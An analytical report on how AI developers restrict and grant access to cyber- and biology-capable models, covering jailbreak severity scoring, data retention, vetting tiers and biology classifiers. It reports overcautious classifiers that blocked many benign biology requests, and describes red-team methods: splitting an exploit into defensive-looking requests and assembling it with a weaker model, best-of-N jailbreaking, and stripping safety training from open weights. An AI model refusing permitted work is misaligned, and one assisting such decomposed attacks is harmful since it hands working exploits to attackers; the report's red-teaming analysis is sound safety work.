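Some attacks don't fit these categories well. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. It tried to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions its testers split the job into pieces that looked defensive or educational, such as a fix and a test to verify it. Fable 5.1 answered these without being told the overall goal.

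In four of the ten sessions, the testers then got a working exploit by also using a second, weaker model. In three of them, the weaker model assembled the exploit from what Fable 5.1 had written. In the fourth, Fable 5.1 wrote and ran several components, and the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, which would make the result much less worrying, but the *System Card* reports no test of this. The method was laborious and specific to each task. It worked because Anthropic's rules allowed each individual request, so judging individual requests more strictly could have stopped it only by also blocking ordinary defensive work.

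### Scoring severity

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a fuller draft of the severity score it had outlined on 30 June. The draft assigns points to a jailbreak on each of the four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
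| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

The sum gives a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Reviewers may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists.

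Anthropic illustrates the severity scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Severity therefore depends on the date, and rating it requires knowing what other tools can do.

If Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding was right, the finding would probably score zero for capability gain, and the scoring would stop there. Officials also worried about what the next attempt might unlock, which the four criteria do not measure. The power to raise a level could cover that risk, but the two sides would then be arguing over judgement again.

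Anthropic was using the scale by September. The *System Card* states that Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. That statement covers only the top level of the scale, so there could still have been a jailbreak at CJS-3.

### Keeping records to catch slower attacks

Patterns across many requests can reveal misuse that a classifier misses. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason to store prompts and answers long enough to compare them. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept them for 30 days by default on all Mythos-class models, including the public Fable versions, and it says it will not train models on this data.

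Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected businesses with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. Many of these businesses handle privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or other material that only certain people may see. Anthropic allowed only a small group of approved reviewers to read flagged conversations and logged each time they did. But an outside firm still kept a copy, so a regulated company could have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts.

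Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposes a system, designed with more than 100 companies, in which a business can store the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen login details or attempts to develop cyberweapons, and send any warnings to the business to investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers therefore have to provide their own staff to handle the alerts.

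This should work well against a thief using an employee's account, since the company wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. It is much less reassuring if the company itself is misusing the model, because the warning then goes to the culprit. An attacker could also spread the work over accounts at several companies, so that each company stores only part of the evidence. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement how its systems would connect that evidence.

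Anthropic announced the system in September for release later that autumn, but in late November Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still described it as unavailable. Meanwhile, zero data retention is available to eligible businesses using Fable and to some verified security customers using Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has argued that it can't detect the most sophisticated misuse without stored data, so this leaves a gap in detection. The gap matters most for Mythos, where the classifiers also block less. Anthropic is presumably relying on its vetting of those customers.

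OpenAI has tried to avoid the conflict in another way. In August it was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal while preserving zero data retention. Both companies want to learn about misuse without reading their customers' work. Anthropic's design sends the first warning to the customer, while OpenAI's design also sends a signal to OpenAI.

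### Training a separate model for vetted users

OpenAI gives approved security professionals Cyber variants, such as GPT-6 Cyber, that are separately trained to be more permissive than its public models. Anthropic relies much more on safeguards that it can add or remove without changing the model's weights.

Removable safeguards are easier to adjust. After Amazon's report, Anthropic could train a new classifier and put it in front of Fable 5 in under three weeks. It can also lift the biology checks for one customer and the cybersecurity checks for another without training a model for each. Testing is also simpler because the results for Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off show the most that a jailbreak of Fable 5.1 could expose.

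If Anthropic switched off the wrong classifier by mistake, it would give unvetted people access to a model's ability to write working exploits. In a test based on a version of Firefox with some of the browser's defences absent, Mythos 5.1 wrote full working exploits in 245 of 250 trials. Public users of Fable 5.1 send their requests to a model with the same ability, so the safeguards have to hold every time.

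A developer that builds a separate variant for vetted users can keep its most permissive model off the public service and train the public model to refuse. It can also teach the variant specialist skills that the public model lacks. However, the developer then has to train, test and update another model with each generation, and vetted users may have to wait for theirs. The two models may also behave differently in ways unrelated to security, which makes test results for one less informative about the other.

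Separate training does not necessarily remove the danger from the public model, however. If both versions start from the same base, the public one may have most of the same abilities and only refuse more requests. Such refusals offer little protection once somebody has the weights, as the cheap removal of Llama 2-Chat's safety training showed. A thief who copied Fable's weights would be in an even better position, because Mythos has the same weights and the external classifiers would stay on Anthropic's servers.

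Anthropic also lets people use Mythos without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer a model themselves, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only particular outputs, such as a patch or a security alert. Its Claude Security product follows this approach by scanning a customer's code with Mythos 5.2 and suggesting repairs. Businesses on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it without joining the verification programme. Customers cannot ask it to write an exploit, but they can still learn from an alert where a flaw is, so the remaining risk depends on whose code they scan.

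## How do cybersecurity researchers gain access, and what must they accept?

Security researchers who want to use the less restricted models themselves need the developer's approval. In April 2026 Anthropic chose its own partners through Project Glasswing, and in October it opened its Mythos models to applicants. OpenAI has verified applicants since February, and Google admits organisations that apply through its cloud business. As of December, Anthropic and OpenAI relax some safeguards for individuals doing defensive work, but only help approved organisations develop exploits. Anyone given access must accept identity checks and strict login rules, and the developer can end that access.

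### Project Glasswing chose its members

For Glasswing, Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others depend on. The first partners included large technology companies, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic expected them to use Mythos Preview to search their own code, examine compiled programs, secure devices and run penetration tests.

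Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Split evenly among 200 organisations, the full amount would come to $500,000 each, enough for about 25 searches as expensive as the one that found the OpenBSD flaw. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. In return, Anthropic asked partners to share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source, and Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

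On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, bringing the total to around 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many were in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. 9to5Mac (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Samsung and NATO were among the new members. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement did not list them.

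Glasswing had only a few places to offer, so it made sense to start with organisations where a breach would do the most damage. But this criterion measures how much an organisation needs defending, not how far its staff can be trusted. It also left out nearly everyone who might need access. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At 150 new members every eight weeks, Glasswing would have taken about a century to reach the first 100,000.

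### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program takes applications

*Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes the earlier form of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a free scheme that reduced blocking on Opus and Sonnet models for approved professionals. That version had a single level of access and did not include Mythos. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos and split the programme into three tiers, which its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out.

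| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

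The programme is for professionals whose work the classifiers block, such as analysing malware or validating an exploit. Everyday secure development does not require it, because Anthropic's public models already allow that work. Approval relaxes the blocks as far as the tier allows, but some false positives remain.

Defense Access requires the least evidence. Applicants verify their identity or business registration, describe their security work and accept the terms. Organisations must also attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the passwords software uses to reach the model) at least every seven days.

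For Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs one outside credential in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without one can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's in-house red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, must prove that the company has a security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

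These credentials are much harder to fake than a description of one's work, because another organization has already checked the applicant. Defense Access relies more on what applicants write about themselves, and a two-day target leaves little time to investigate them. An identity check can show that an applicant is a real person and gives Anthropic someone to hold responsible, but it reveals little about what they intend to do.

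The login rules guard against stolen logins, which would let a thief skip the vetting. A key that expires after seven days limits how long a thief can use it. From 15 December, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant authentication, such as a hardware key that will not sign in to a fake website, and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. Anthropic enforces some of these rules itself by keeping a customer's workspace inactive until its settings meet the requirements. For other upper-tier rules, including background checks on staff, it relies on the customer's assurance that they have been followed.

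Glasswing's members moved into Specialized Access and did not need new approval for current models. Other applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain what work they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic directs most infrastructure operators to Defense Access.

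Some uses stay banned in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

In a September letter to a customer, Anthropic (2026) also ruled out ransomware development, whatever the customer's status. The ban on stated malicious intent will catch only attackers careless enough to reveal their intent. Most of the other bans concern what happens after a break-in, so they leave room for legitimate testers, who usually need to show that they could get in, not that they could wipe the disks.

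Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems and bug bounty work that approved users do independently. A firm that wants to use the model for its customers must apply again for each service. Its staff may run the model and deliver a finished report. For defensive work, the firm may also apply to offer a product whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. This limit keeps people Anthropic has not vetted from using the model through an approved firm.

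Under an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an organisation might not get access if its main business falls outside defence or if Anthropic cannot confirm who it is. Anthropic also considers whether local law could compel the organisation to hand over its access, so an honest company could be refused because of where it operates. Anthropic is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

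Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days and keep any lower tier they have. Reapplying helps if a certificate was missing, but not if the problem is the law of the country they work in. The support page mentions no appeal. Anthropic also reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The September letter offered a form for disputing individual blocks, so a customer could contest one blocked request more easily than the loss of the whole account's access.

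Access can also lapse if an organisation exceeds the user limit for its tier. Every workspace using that tier then loses access until the number of users is back within the limit. All administrators count towards the limit.

### OpenAI admitted individuals from the start

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* set out the first terms, which prohibited stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

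In April OpenAI added higher tiers for people willing to give more proof that they were defenders. The highest tier included access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less security work. It could, for example, analyse compiled programs. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* reported that the programme was growing to include thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

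Anthropic had announced Glasswing only a week before. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the two approaches, noting that only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview. The companies faced similar risks, but Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely and picked a small group to receive it. OpenAI wanted to get its tools to more defenders, so it relied on checks of applicants that it could repeat thousands of times to keep attackers out.

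Trusted Access for Cyber then became part of a larger effort called Daybreak. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, Daybreak included the newer model GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex Security, an agent that finds flaws and helps write patches. It also let security companies such as Cloudflare build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products. In August, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber and split access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

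OpenAI's Blue access is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches, and it reduces refusals on some of the company's general models. Red access is for penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development, and it adds the specially trained Cyber models. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI acknowledges that some may have Red as an exception. The newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval on top of Red, and API requests to it must come from internet addresses the customer has registered.

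OpenAI has also tried to reach defenders who could not otherwise pay. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* describes support for state and local governments, infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. But OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that registering interest does not guarantee funding or model access.

### GPT-6 Astra went to the public with a Critical rating

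On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Astra received this rating because, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without step-by-step human direction, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview over similar abilities. OpenAI instead released Astra in stages, first to vetted Daybreak enterprises and then to paid ChatGPT plans, according to Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI ships GPT-6 Astra*.

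Because OpenAI was releasing Astra to the public, it relied heavily on the model's safeguards. It trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards and can use Astra for secure code review, threat modelling and patching.

Blue members get the same standard safeguards on Astra. Only Red organisations get fewer refusals there and on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Blue members must use an older or smaller model, such as GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, to get relaxed safeguards. OpenAI says it is working to extend these to Blue members on Astra. For now, Blue approval makes no difference on OpenAI's strongest general model, a considerable limit for a tier that OpenAI recommends as the starting point for most security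 teams.

Blue members can also lose their approval without misusing anything. Individuals who turn off the required account security, or no longer have a qualifying hardware key on the account, may lose approval and have to apply again. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

After correcting a technical issue in the verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue accounts. It apologised and accepted that the error was its own, but those users still had to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access. They had a stronger claim than most rejected applicants, and a right of appeal would have been useful to them.

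### Google held back Gemini 4 Argon for 13 days

Google launched its own scheme, the Fairwind Program, on 2 September. Flynn (2026) wrote in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the programme would prioritise governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose technology many others build on. It already had more than 650 partners. They initially got Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, and CodeMender, an agent that uses the model to write and check patches.

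Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team. Google runs background checks on their security history and ethical record, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Partners may give the cyber model only to internal teams that handle security, incident response or penetration testing. They must use phishing-resistant login and track how their employees use the model, and they may not share or resell access. Permitted work includes malware analysis, reverse engineering and authorised attack simulations, for defence or academic research.

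On 30 September Google announced a much more capable general model, Gemini 4 Argon, but withheld it from the public "for now" (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It went first to a set of trusted defenders in Fairwind. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that those defenders and Google's internal teams would get a version without cyber guardrails. Google said that releasing capabilities at this level safely required a phased approach. It was still adjusting the guardrails with feedback from early testers, strengthening its protections against cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, and taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing process.

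The restriction ended on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers would have access. Argon remains generally available, with safeguards. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reported that Google was adding hundreds of partners to Fairwind at the same time, so general release did not replace the restricted programme.

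Thirteen days is a short head start for defenders, given how slowly many software flaws are fixed. The delay probably helped Google more, since it could watch experienced testers use Argon before setting the public guardrails. Google reported that outside testers unlocked less than 1% of the biology sub-tasks they tried, which is encouraging but does not show how well the cyber guardrails work.

### The four programmes compared

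| | Project Glasswing (April to October) | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak | Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gets in** | About 200 organisations | Organisations; individuals in the lowest tier | Organisations; individuals in Blue | Governments, infrastructure operators, technology and security companies |
| **Check** | Anthropic's selection and security requirements | Identity or business verification; outside credentials for Red Team; US government involvement for Specialized | Identity check and hardware key for individuals; separate review of organisations, stricter for Red | Background check on the organisation |
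| **Capabilities** | Mythos Preview for finding flaws and penetration testing; Mythos 5 for some partners from June | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with fewer blocks; exploit development from Red Team up | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: exploit development, fewer refusals on Astra, Cyber models | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber; Argon without cyber guardrails for a first group |
| **Monitoring** | Stored prompts and answers by default for Mythos-class models from June | Stored data and human review of safety flags, with exemptions | Automated safety checks; GPT-6 Cyber customers without data retention must use Private Safety Processing | Partners track employees' use; Google's monitors can stop Argon mid-task |
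| **How access ends** | Members moved to Specialized Access in October | Anthropic withdraws it at its discretion; too many users suspends it | Individuals lose it if their plan or account security no longer qualifies; OpenAI can also make policy decisions | Google's launch announcement gives no procedure |

In all four programmes, the developer mostly vets the organisation, and the organisation decides which employees use the model. A bank with a good security record can therefore give access to an employee the developer has not vetted. Anthropic limits this risk in its upper tiers by capping the number of users and allowing only members of the team named in the application. Individual applicants have no employer to vouch for them, which may be one reason developers offer them less.

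### How an independent bug hunter would fare

A bug hunter who works alone, for example, might find flaws in companies' products and collect rewards through their bug bounty schemes. A compiled app keeps crashing in a suspicious way, and she wants a model to find the cause, confirm that it is a security flaw and write an exploit that shows how much damage an attacker could do. The app maker's bounty rules allow all of this.

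She could not have joined Glasswing in April because Anthropic was selecting organisations. Its separate route for open-source maintainers would have helped her only if she was one. If the app's maker was a partner, its staff might have used Mythos Preview to find the flaw before she did.

In December she can apply to the Cyber Verification Program if she has a paid plan. She needs a physical passport or other government photo ID, and a phone because Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer in two days. If she is approved, Defense Access lets her use Mythos 5.2, though on the Pro plan she must buy usage credits for it. Her bounty work counts as internal use because she does it for herself, not for a client.

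Mythos can now help her find the cause of the crash and confirm the flaw. Developing the exploit requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. The two tasks may be hard to separate in practice, because researchers usually confirm a flaw by triggering it, and a reliable trigger is often the first part of an exploit. She may not learn where Anthropic's limit is until a classifier blocks her.

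She could try to get round the limit by setting up a company. A one-person firm cannot use the small-firm route, which requires two certified testers. A recent CVE credit would be enough evidence for a testing firm, but the credit must be in the firm's name, so the flaws she reported under her own name would not count. She would also need a business-type account, company-controlled devices, controls on outgoing network traffic and background checks, presumably on herself. Even then, Anthropic does not guarantee approval.

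To apply for Daybreak Blue, a researcher must be at least 18, live in a supported region and have an eligible paid plan. She registers at least two secure ways to sign in, including an approved type of physical security key, and saves her recovery keys. Then she verifies her identity and waits for a decision. If she is approved, she must switch Daybreak on before she sends her request, because OpenAI leaves it off by default.

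GPT-6 Sol will then refuse less of her defensive work, but her access to GPT-6.2 Astra will be the same as any other customer's. In April she would have done much better with OpenAI, which was admitting thousands of individuals while Anthropic admitted none to Glasswing. By December Anthropic, not OpenAI, was offering individuals its strongest model with relaxed safeguards. OpenAI's standard safeguards might allow some of what Anthropic's block, so the comparison is imperfect. Neither company lets her use its models for exploit development through its individual route.

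She has no route into Fairwind. Since 13 October she has been able to subscribe to Argon with its public guardrails, and as a Google Cloud customer she could use CodeMender with publicly available models, but neither is much help with the exploit. She can write it by hand, as bug hunters did before these models existed, or use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. An attacker who found the same crash could do the same without waiting for approval.

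## How do biologists gain access to restricted models, tools and data?

Biologists, like penetration testers, mostly gain access through an employer or university that a developer has vetted. They waited longer than penetration testers for access from Anthropic, which blocked almost all biology on Claude Fable 5 when it launched in June 2026 and did not announce the first life scientists in a programme for its restricted models until late August. OpenAI keeps a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, for approved users. But much specialised biology software is free to download, and its developers are often academics who have no staff to check applicants.

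### Why biology is harder to divide than cybersecurity

A ban on working with dangerous biological material would also block the development of some medicines. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, to explain why Anthropic cannot simply block dangerous biology. To develop the drug, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. Live vaccines are a more obvious case, since their makers have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent.

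Cybersecurity has the same ambiguity, but a developer has more evidence for deciding whom to trust, because the owner of a computer system can give a tester written permission to attack it. Nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone a pathogen might infect. Software can also be repaired after a mistake, even if slowly. There is no equivalent repair for an escaped pathogen, since a vaccine may take months or years to develop and then has to reach people one by one.

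One advantage in biology is that other people, especially the companies that manufacture DNA to order, have a chance to intervene before a design can be used. A software exploit can run as soon as someone has written it, whereas a biological design is only information until someone with a laboratory, materials and practical skill makes it.

Checking credentials is a good way to exclude amateurs, but it may do little to stop applicants who already have a laboratory and could do the most harm. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which says several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a programme could employ trained scientists and apply through a respectable-looking institute.

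### Fable 5 and the blocked biology questions

Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it was no longer sure this was enough. It was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and its models had become better at practical scientific work.

In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use this type of virus to carry genes into cells. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had developed the virus variants and not published them, so the models could not have memorised the answers. But shell assembly is the easiest trait to predict in this setting. The test is evidence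 that general models are catching up with specialist tools, though it falls far short of showing that a model could design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, knowing that many of these requests would be harmless. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

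On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what to allow and block, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. The new classifier interrupted users far less often when they asked Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or help with a biology course, and clinicians could get more help with their work.

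In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. If the old and new classifiers received the same requests, and the new one let nothing harmful through, then about 85% of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. That share is high, but to be expected from a classifier built to block nearly all of biology.

In September, Anthropic described the figure more narrowly, as an 85% drop for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is little help to a working biologist. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model. A scientist developing a live vaccine would therefore get much of her help from Opus, although a doctor could ask Fable how such a vaccine works. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

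By August, blocked biology requests went to a better fallback model, the newer Opus 5. On 27 August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted places to researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions, and credits of up to $50,000 per project. Its earlier credits had gone largely to the biological sciences, but it still limited biology and chemistry researchers, unlike other researchers, to Opus-class models.

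### What the block costs researchers

Protein design is one example of what those researchers were missing. Many drugs work by binding to a target in the body, and finding a molecule that binds tightly is an early step in developing such a drug. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source design tools and sent its designs to two outside organisations for laboratory testing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs bound, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%.

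The software in that experiment was available to anyone, but Mythos supplied the skill to use it. In an earlier project, Mythos 5 chose where on the target to bind, selected and ran the design programs, and recovered from failures. This suggests that restricting a general model can matter even when the specialist tools are open, because the model can take the place of an expert operator. The restriction matters much less for a group that already employs such an expert.

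Anthropic's own scientists could use Mythos 5 for drug design without waiting for an access programme. They reported that it sped up parts of the work by about ten times, and that nine of 14 protein targets produced strong candidates, which the company was investigating. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic acknowledges that it obtained its results partly with Mythos while life science research was blocked in its most capable model. So for a time Anthropic could pursue drug candidates with help that most outside drug developers could not get. The safety argument for the restriction may still be right, but a company in this position has a commercial interest in who gets access and when, which is a good reason to involve someone else in the decision.

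The restricted and unrestricted models also differ little on a test of designing new binding proteins. Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2, the current restricted model, and 82.6% for Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, with its safeguards off. Opus 5.5 therefore outperformed Mythos 5.1, which scored 79.1% and which Anthropic had reserved for vetted scientists in September. Restricting only the top model would become less useful as ordinary models caught up, so cheaper models also need safeguards as they gain the same capability.

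The biology safeguards have very little effect on scientific work in general. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests whether a model can carry out research tasks on a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. An astronomer would probably not notice the difference. The burden falls almost entirely on people in the restricted fields.

### The Life Sciences Verification Program

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it said it planned to enrol a small number of biologists in an access programme "in the coming weeks", from organisations doing both basic and applied work. The export order closed both models three days later. Eleven weeks after the launch, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled its first participants.

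Anthropic had also scaled back its plan to remove the biology safeguards for these researchers. By September it was calling the scheme the Life Sciences Verification Program and offering Mythos 5.1 with safeguards "designed for professional research and development activities". All other safeguards stayed in place. Participants therefore face looser restrictions, but some of their requests may still be blocked. Anthropic says the programme covers Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, which makes sense because Opus 5.5 performs well without its safeguards.

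The US government has been more involved in Anthropic's biology programme than in most of its cybersecurity programme, where it joins the review only for the highest tier. Anthropic developed the biology programme and enrolled its first participants in partnership with the government. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was working with the government to admit more partners in the US and abroad. With Mythos 5.2 in November, life scientists could apply for access.

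A government can vet applicants using knowledge that a company lacks, such as intelligence about weapons programmes. This is particularly useful because an applicant who lies about their purpose may have real scientific credentials. But a foreign laboratory's chances of approval may then depend on its country's relations with Washington as well as on its own safety record.

Participants must also accept the usual 30-day storage of prompts and answers, from which some security customers are exempt. A drug company may therefore have to leave information about unpublished compounds in Anthropic's records for a month, at least until the system for storing those records in the customer's own cloud is ready. Anthropic has a reason to be stricter with biology, since a dangerous project could look like ordinary research in any single request.

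### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI restricted a biology model before Anthropic did. In April 2026 it announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life science research, and offered it only to approved users, at first qualified organisations in the United States. *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice by the Georgetown University policy centre CSET about a *TIME* article, lists GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos as examples of companies holding back their most capable models. The Digital Rights Foundation asked in *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) who would count as a legitimate user, particularly outside Western institutions.

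Many biologists only want the ordinary model to stop refusing their requests and do not need a specialist one. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate OpenAI tier for them. It is open to organisations, which must verify their identity and show that the research fits their mission. Permitted work includes vaccine and drug development, genomics, public health, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which would cover an investor examining a biotechnology company.

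OpenAI limits each customer to the activities in its approved application. An organisation must report any material change to the information it gave, and failing to do so breaches the contract. These rules are a reasonable check on misuse, but research often changes direction. A laboratory approved to study one disease might not have permission to follow up a finding about another.

The terms also pay close attention to the applicant's own staff. They ask organisations to attest to:

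- policies on misconduct and ways to report it, such as an anonymous channel
- basic controls on insiders, including regular reviews of who has access and background checks where appropriate
- a named person who monitors insider threats and oversees use of the programme

An organisation that suspects unauthorised access or misuse must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can end access without a refund, and customers who break the terms generally have to cover third-party claims.

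The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, explain the concern with insiders in biology. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them. He had died before charges were brought, so no court tested the case, but he would have passed almost any check of credentials and affiliation. A colleague or supervisor is better placed than an AI company to notice when something is wrong with such a person. But OpenAI relies on the organisation's word that these controls exist and work.

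OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar scheme for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before giving them a less restricted service. Established universities and drug companies usually have such controls and people who can document them. A new company or a small laboratory may work just as carefully but find it much harder to prove that.

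None of these checks can establish what a scientist intends. Anthropic closed several researchers' accounts in 2026 after their activity raised concerns about biological weapons, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Anthropic could not tell whether the researchers' purpose was harmful, but it acted because they had concealed what they were doing. I think that was reasonable, though a scientist in an unsupported country might hide her location simply because she has no permitted way to use the model.

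### Biological tools that anyone can download

Specialised biological models raise a different problem, because a university laboratory may publish one alongside a paper without a hosted service to control access to it. *The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, assessed 57 such tools and placed 13 in its highest category of concern. Most of those 13 were fully open.

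Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data instead of vetting users. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, and its university partners excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA that anyone can download. This approach requires no application and does not inconvenience most users. But Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that further training on viral data could restore some of the missing ability. Once a model is public, control therefore depends on who can get the viral data.

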